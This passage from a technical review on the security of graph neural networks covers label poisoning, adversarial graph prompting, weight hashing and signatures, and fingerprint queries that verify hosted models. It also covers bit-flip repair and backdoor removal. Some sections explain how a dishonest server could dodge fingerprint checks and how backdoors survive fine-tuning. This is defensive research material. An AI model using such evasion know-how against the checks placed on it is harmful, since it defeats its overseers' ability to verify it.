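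The second version could make label poisoning worse. If one of the five labels for a class is false, the MLP learns from it, and its predictions may spread the error to many other nodes.

*Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (Zhang, Jiang and Tang, 2026) introduces AGP, a method that trains prompts against simulated attacks. AGP repeatedly searches for changes to the features and edges that increase the loss, then updates the prompts and the classifier to reduce it. The frozen encoder is a five-layer GNN pretrained on two million molecules. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over seven molecular datasets when an attacker changes both features and edges at test time. GPF adds one learned prompt vector to every node's features.

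| Method | Share of weights trained | Unaltered molecules | Altered molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 71.9 | 57.4 |
| GPF | 0.01% | 71.4 | 53.6 |
| AGP | 2.6% | 73.3 | 68.9 |

GPF also freezes the encoder, yet it did worse than full fine-tuning on the altered molecules, so freezing alone gave no protection against this attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained AGP's prompts only on clean molecules, the prompts scored 54.5 on altered ones in one dataset. Adding the simulated attacks to the training raised the score to 72.7. The test used the same attack algorithm as the training, so the result may overstate how well AGP would resist a different attack.

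Training against altered molecules also relies on correct labels. If a contractor labels a toxic compound as safe, AGP will train the model to keep classifying it as safe even when someone changes the molecule's features.

### When the attacker chooses every label

All of these defences require the owner to run the training, and the certificates also require some labels to be outside the attacker's control. When the attacker can flip every label, the certified ratio is zero for every architecture that Sabanayagam and colleagues tested. With two classes, flipping every label is the name swap discussed earlier. It leaves every product $y_iy_j$ unchanged, so the weights $\alpha$ stay the same and every score changes sign, whatever the encoder.

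A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can face this problem too, but it can add its own trusted labels. If it adds 100 trusted labels to a customer's 50, the customer controls a third of the data, and the integer program can hold the trusted labels fixed while it searches over the customer's. The company could then refuse to release a model if the customer's labels can change certain predictions, such as "toxic" for known poisons.

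Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the trusted labels, unfreeze the encoder, remove the limit $C$ and train without CoLAT.

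## Detecting and repairing a graph network whose weights were changed

Someone who suspects that an attacker altered a GNN's weights must first check for changes, then either restore the original or repair the altered copy. Checking is easy with access to the weight file but harder through a service that returns only predictions. Research on repair has concentrated on flipped bits, backdoors and poisoned training data. Nobody appears to have tested a repair method on a released GNN that an attacker fine-tuned to mispredict on ordinary inputs.

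### File hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing one bit of a weight produces a completely different digest. The publisher posts the digest, and users compute it again from the file they downloaded. Computing the digest takes less than a second for CheMeleon, whose weights are about 35 MB.

The comparison is useful only if the digest comes from somewhere the attacker does not control. Someone who can replace the weights on a download page can often replace the digest next to them. To guard against this, the publisher can digitally sign the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot sign an altered file. Users still need to obtain the genuine public key, but only once.

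Very short digests are unsafe. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Crossfire*, flipped random bits in weight matrices and found that one-byte digests missed up to 0.66% of the changes, while two-byte digests missed none. Those detection rates are good enough for accidental faults, but an attacker can keep adjusting a harmful file until its digest matches that of the original. With a four-byte digest, this takes about four billion tries, which an ordinary computer can manage. Digests of 32 bytes or more, the usual length for published files, make the search infeasible.

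Comparing digests shows that a file changed but not why. The digest changes whether a chemist adapts CheMeleon to predict solubility, an attacker trains it on false toxicity labels, or someone saves the weights at lower precision. The chemist can sign the adapted file, but the signature shows only who made it. If the chemist also published the labels, code and random seed, anyone could check the fine-tuning by repeating it and comparing digests, provided the software gives identical results every time.

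Digests do not help customers of a prediction service, who cannot read the stored file. A dishonest server could report the original model's digest while running a different model.

### Checking a model through its predictions

*Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether a trained node classifier has changed since its owner uploaded it to a cloud platform. The platform returns only the predicted class for each node. Before the upload, the owner or a trusted verifier chooses some "fingerprint" nodes and records their predicted classes. The verifier later queries the same nodes, and a single mismatch shows that the model has changed.

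If the service returned probabilities, one query would usually be enough, because almost any change to the weights would alter them. Predicted classes are less sensitive, so the verifier looks for nodes whose class changes easily. A verifier who knows the weights $\theta$ gives each node $v$ the score

$$\Phi_v=\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial L(f_\theta(v),\hat y_v)}{\partial\theta_j}\right|$$

where $\hat y_v$ is the class that the model currently predicts and $L$ is the loss for that class. A verifier without the weights uses one minus the probability of the predicted class, which favours the nodes the model is least sure about.

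In the six-node graph with the published head $(2,-2)$, both formulas give nodes 3 and 4 a score of 0.27 and the other nodes 0.12, so the verifier would query nodes 3 and 4. When the attacker mislabels node 1, node 3 flips first, and the test detects the attack one step before node 1 flips. No change to this head can flip another node without also flipping node 3 or node 4, so two queries are enough to check the whole graph. A real network is unlikely to have such a small set of nodes that covers every possible change.

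The method has four versions, because the verifier may or may not know the weights and the service may or may not accept new graphs. If the service uses one fixed graph, the verifier can send only node identifiers, so it must choose fingerprint nodes from that graph. If the service accepts new graphs, the verifier can edit features and edges to make the fingerprint nodes more sensitive before uploading the graph. The algorithm makes these edits one at a time and skips any that would change a prediction.

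### Detection rates for five attacks

Wu and colleagues tested small two-layer GCNs on three citation networks and on Polblogs, a network of political blogs. They used five attacks, none of which was fine-tuning. Three flip the highest exponent bit of either a random parameter or a bias in the first or last layer, which can make a small weight extremely large. The other two replace the whole model with one trained on an altered graph. One of these adds edges to the graph at random, and the other uses Mettack, an algorithm that chooses harmful changes.

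The table shows how often a single query detected each attack when the verifier knew the weights.

| Attack | Cora, random node | Cora, chosen node | Cora, edited new graph | Polblogs, chosen node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip, random parameter | 3% | 71% | 67% | 58% |
| Bit flip, first-layer bias | 95% | 96% | 100% | 43% |
| Bit flip, last-layer bias | 38% | 50% | 38% | 100% |
| Replacement, random edges | 34% | 65% | 100% | 77% |
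| Replacement, Mettack | 35% | 59% | 100% | 18% |

Most detections needed fewer than ten nodes. Random selection needed between one and seven times as many queries as selection by score to catch every attack, depending on the attack and dataset. Selecting nodes by score sometimes made detection worse. On Citeseer, a node chosen by score revealed the first-layer attack 43% of the time, compared with 73% for a random node.

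Wu and colleagues counted a bit flip only if it reduced accuracy by more than 5%, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the method catches attacks that change only a few predictions. A broad fine-tuning attack should be easy to detect. If it changes 46% of predictions, which is about the average accuracy loss from one edit on ogbn-arxiv, seven random queries have a 99% chance of finding a change. If a targeted attack changes 1% of predictions, the verifier needs about 300 random queries for a 95% chance. Querying sensitive nodes might detect the attack sooner, unless the attacker also trains the model to keep its predictions for those nodes.

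The test also cannot distinguish a harmful update from a legitimate one, so the owner must choose new fingerprints after every planned update. *COPYCOP* (2026) describes fingerprints for proving who owns a GNN, but like PreGIP's watermark, they survive fine-tuning, so they cannot show that a model has been fine-tuned.

### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker who controls the server's answers can compute the same scores, guess which nodes the verifier will query, and answer those queries with a clean copy of the model. Wu and colleagues therefore have the verifier draw a random pool of nodes first and choose the highest-scoring ones from that pool. If the attacker answers honestly for $m_A$ of the graph's $N$ nodes and the verifier queries $m_V$ nodes, the attacker escapes detection with a probability of about

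$$\left(\frac{m_A}{N}\right)^{m_V}$$

On Cora, if an attacker has honest answers for 1,000 of the 2,708 nodes, the chance that those nodes include all ten queried is about 1 in 21,000. The formula assumes that both sets of nodes are chosen at random. In practice, both sides favour high-scoring nodes, so the attacker's real chance is higher.

In an experiment on Cora, an attacker who answered honestly for more than 2,500 nodes could bypass only about 20% of the verification queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that answering honestly for so many nodes makes the attack far less effective, which is true of a broad attack. But a targeted attacker may need only one false answer and can answer honestly for the other 2,707 nodes. Ten random queries would include the target 0.4% of the time. The verifier should therefore also query the predictions that matter most, such as "toxic" for known poisons,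 even if those nodes have low scores.

### Clean copies and Crossfire

An owner who finds a change can simply reload a clean copy, which is cheap to store for a network as small as CheMeleon. Kummer and colleagues argue that reloading is often inefficient and causes delays. Their method, Crossfire, repairs flipped bits in place. It works on GNNs that store each weight as an 8-bit integer:

1. Before deployment, set the smallest 75% of the weights to zero. Rescale some neurons to make them attractive targets, and store clean copies of their weights in protected memory.
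2. Store a hash of each layer and shorter hashes of the sum of each row and column.
3. While the network is running, check the layer hashes. If one no longer matches, use the row and column hashes to find the altered weights.
4. Restore a weight from its clean copy if there is one. Otherwise, undo its highest bits if it lies outside the layer's original range, or set it to zero.
5. Check the layer hash again to see whether the repair was exact.

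Setting a weight to zero is often the right repair, because attackers tend to flip bits in weights at or near zero and most of the weights were originally zero. None of the steps needs labels.

Kummer and colleagues tested Crossfire on five-layer GNNs for six molecular datasets. It restored every weight exactly in more than half of cases when a standard attack flipped up to 25 bits. When an attack designed for GNNs flipped 15 bits, Crossfire did so in 41% of cases, compared with 5% for the next-best defence. Inexact repairs were still useful, since prediction quality returned to over 99% of its original level even after 55 flips.

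Fine-tuning is a different problem because it can change almost every weight by a small amount. The layer hashes would detect this, but the row and column hashes would mark whole matrices as altered. Few of the new weights would fall outside the original range, and setting the rest to zero would destroy the network.

### GraphNAD: removing a backdoor with little clean data

There may be no clean copy to restore if the original publisher put a backdoor in the network. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* presents GraphNAD, a method for removing backdoors from networks that classify whole graphs. The defender has a few correctly labelled graphs but does not know the trigger or the class the attacker wants. The method trains two versions of the network:

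1. Copy the suspect network and fine-tune the copy on the clean graphs for ten epochs. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original network is the student.
2. Run the clean graphs through both networks. At each layer, compute how strongly the network responds to each node $v$:

$$a_v=\frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}\sum_c|F_{cv}|^p$$

Here $F_{cv}$ is node $v$'s activation in channel $c$, $d_v$ is its number of edges, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of edges at any node. $p=2$ generally worked best.

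3. Measure how the representations change from one layer to another in each network, for every pair of layers.
4. Train the student for 30 epochs on the sum of three losses. The first is cross-entropy on the clean labels. The second is the distance between the two networks' values of $a$, scaled to unit length, and the third is the difference between their layer-to-layer changes.

A backdoored network responds very strongly to a trigger's nodes. Clean graphs contain no trigger, so the teacher and student behave almost identically on them. Raising the activations to a power enlarges the small differences that remain, so training has more to correct in the student.

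With 3% clean data, GraphNAD reduced the success rates of three attacks on four datasets from 43–100% to 0.5–3.5%. Accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, and the largest loss was 5.7 points. The 3% is a share of the whole dataset, which is about 33 graphs for PROTEINS.

Plain fine-tuning did much worse. The table shows how often an attack called GTA still succeeded on PROTEINS after fine-tuning, compared with an average of 93.9% before. GAT and GIN are two other common types of GNN.

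| Clean data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (56 graphs) | 84.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| 10% (111 graphs) | 79.7% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| 15% (167 graphs) | 72.1% | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| 20% (223 graphs) | 63.4% | 38.9% | 22.9% |

According to the paper, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring attack success below 25%, but in these results that holds only for GIN. GraphNAD reduced the same attack's success rate on GIN to 1.5% with 3% clean data. The two extra losses account for much of the improvement. In one comparison, the success rate was 38.7% without them, 3.6% with only the loss on node responses, and 0.6% with both.

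GraphNAD was less reliable in harder tests. When the attacker designed the trigger to produce normal-looking responses, GraphNAD kept the attack's success rate below 8%, but accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations. When the defender cleaned a model for one set of compounds (AIDS) using labelled compounds from another (NCI1), one attack still succeeded 18% of the time.

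*No Matter What You Do* (2024) describes an earlier GNN defence that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. The paper reports reducing attack success to 10% with 1% clean data. But a low success rate does not prove the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers attackers who have no access to the model's weights but reactivate a backdoor that survives such cleaning.

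### Analysis: how many labels does overwriting take?

In the editing experiments, a single label changed an ordinary prediction and often many others, so learned behaviour is not always hard to overwrite. Weakening a backdoor took 223 clean graphs because clean labels do not contradict the backdoor.

Suppose the six-node graph has a third feature that is zero for all six nodes, and the attacker uses a nonzero value of it as the trigger. The attacker publishes the head $(2,-2,-5)$, which classifies every ordinary node correctly. A class A node with smoothed features $(1,0,1)$ gets a score of $2-5=-3$, so the trigger makes the model predict class B. Training on correct labels for the original six nodes never changes the third weight, because the feature it multiplies is always zero. Training on one correctly labelled node with the trigger fixes the prediction in two steps of size 1.

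In a deep network, clean and triggered inputs use some of the same weights, so training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor. But even a large amount of clean data may not remove it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoored text-retrieval model, not a graph network, whose trigger still lowered answer quality after the model was fine-tuned on 27,500 clean examples. The drop was 29 to 30 points on one question-answering dataset and 23 to 24 on another. Backdoors that attackers train to survive fine-tuning may last even longer.

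The 20% figure is a poor guide to how many labels an attacker needs, because the attacker's false labels contradict the model's predictions.

A defender could use the same advantage to repair an ordinary prediction with the compound's true label, but first has to find the compounds that the altered model gets wrong. One way is to train an independent model, such as a random forest, and run laboratory tests on the compounds where the two models disagree.

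GraphNAD's results do not show that it could repair damage from fine-tuning on false labels. It relies on the network responding unusually strongly to a trigger, which a model damaged this way may not do. The teacher may also make the same mistakes as the student if the clean graphs are unlike the compounds the attacker targeted.

### Repairing ordinary predictions

The closest evidence on repairing ordinary predictions comes from networks trained on bad data. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested their method, Cognac, on GCNs whose training data contained swapped labels or false edges between two classes. Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy even when the developer had identified only 5% of the corrupted nodes or edges.

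Cognac first inverts the features of the known bad nodes to find the neighbours whose predictions change most. It pushes these neighbours' representations away from those of the bad nodes and towards those of their other neighbours. It then raises the loss on the known bad labels and lowers it on the remaining data, using a separate optimiser for each. It repeats both stages.

In one comparison on Coauthor-CS, Cognac raised accuracy on the two affected classes from 44.3% to 79.3%, compared with 90.1% for a model trained on fully correct data. It also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 89.8% to 82.3%. Cognac often did better than retraining without the known bad data, because a retrained model learns again from the errors the developer has not found.

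The method would suit the laboratory that discovers some false labels from a contractor, because the laboratory has the training data and can trace more of that contractor's labels. Someone who downloads an altered GNN usually has neither the attacker's labels nor the data they were assigned to.

*GraphMU* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) repairs GCNs trained on graphs with altered edges, altered features or injected nodes. It removes or corrects the suspicious parts of the graph and fine-tunes the network on the surrounding nodes. Five rounds of fine-tuning worked best. With more rounds, the networks for Cora and Citeseer could become less accurate than before the repair, which the team attributes to overfitting. On Cora, the repair took between 0.4 and 4.4 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for retraining. For one attack on the larger Pubmed graph, the repair took at least 53 seconds and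 retraining only 19, so an owner who still has the data may do better to clean it and retrain.
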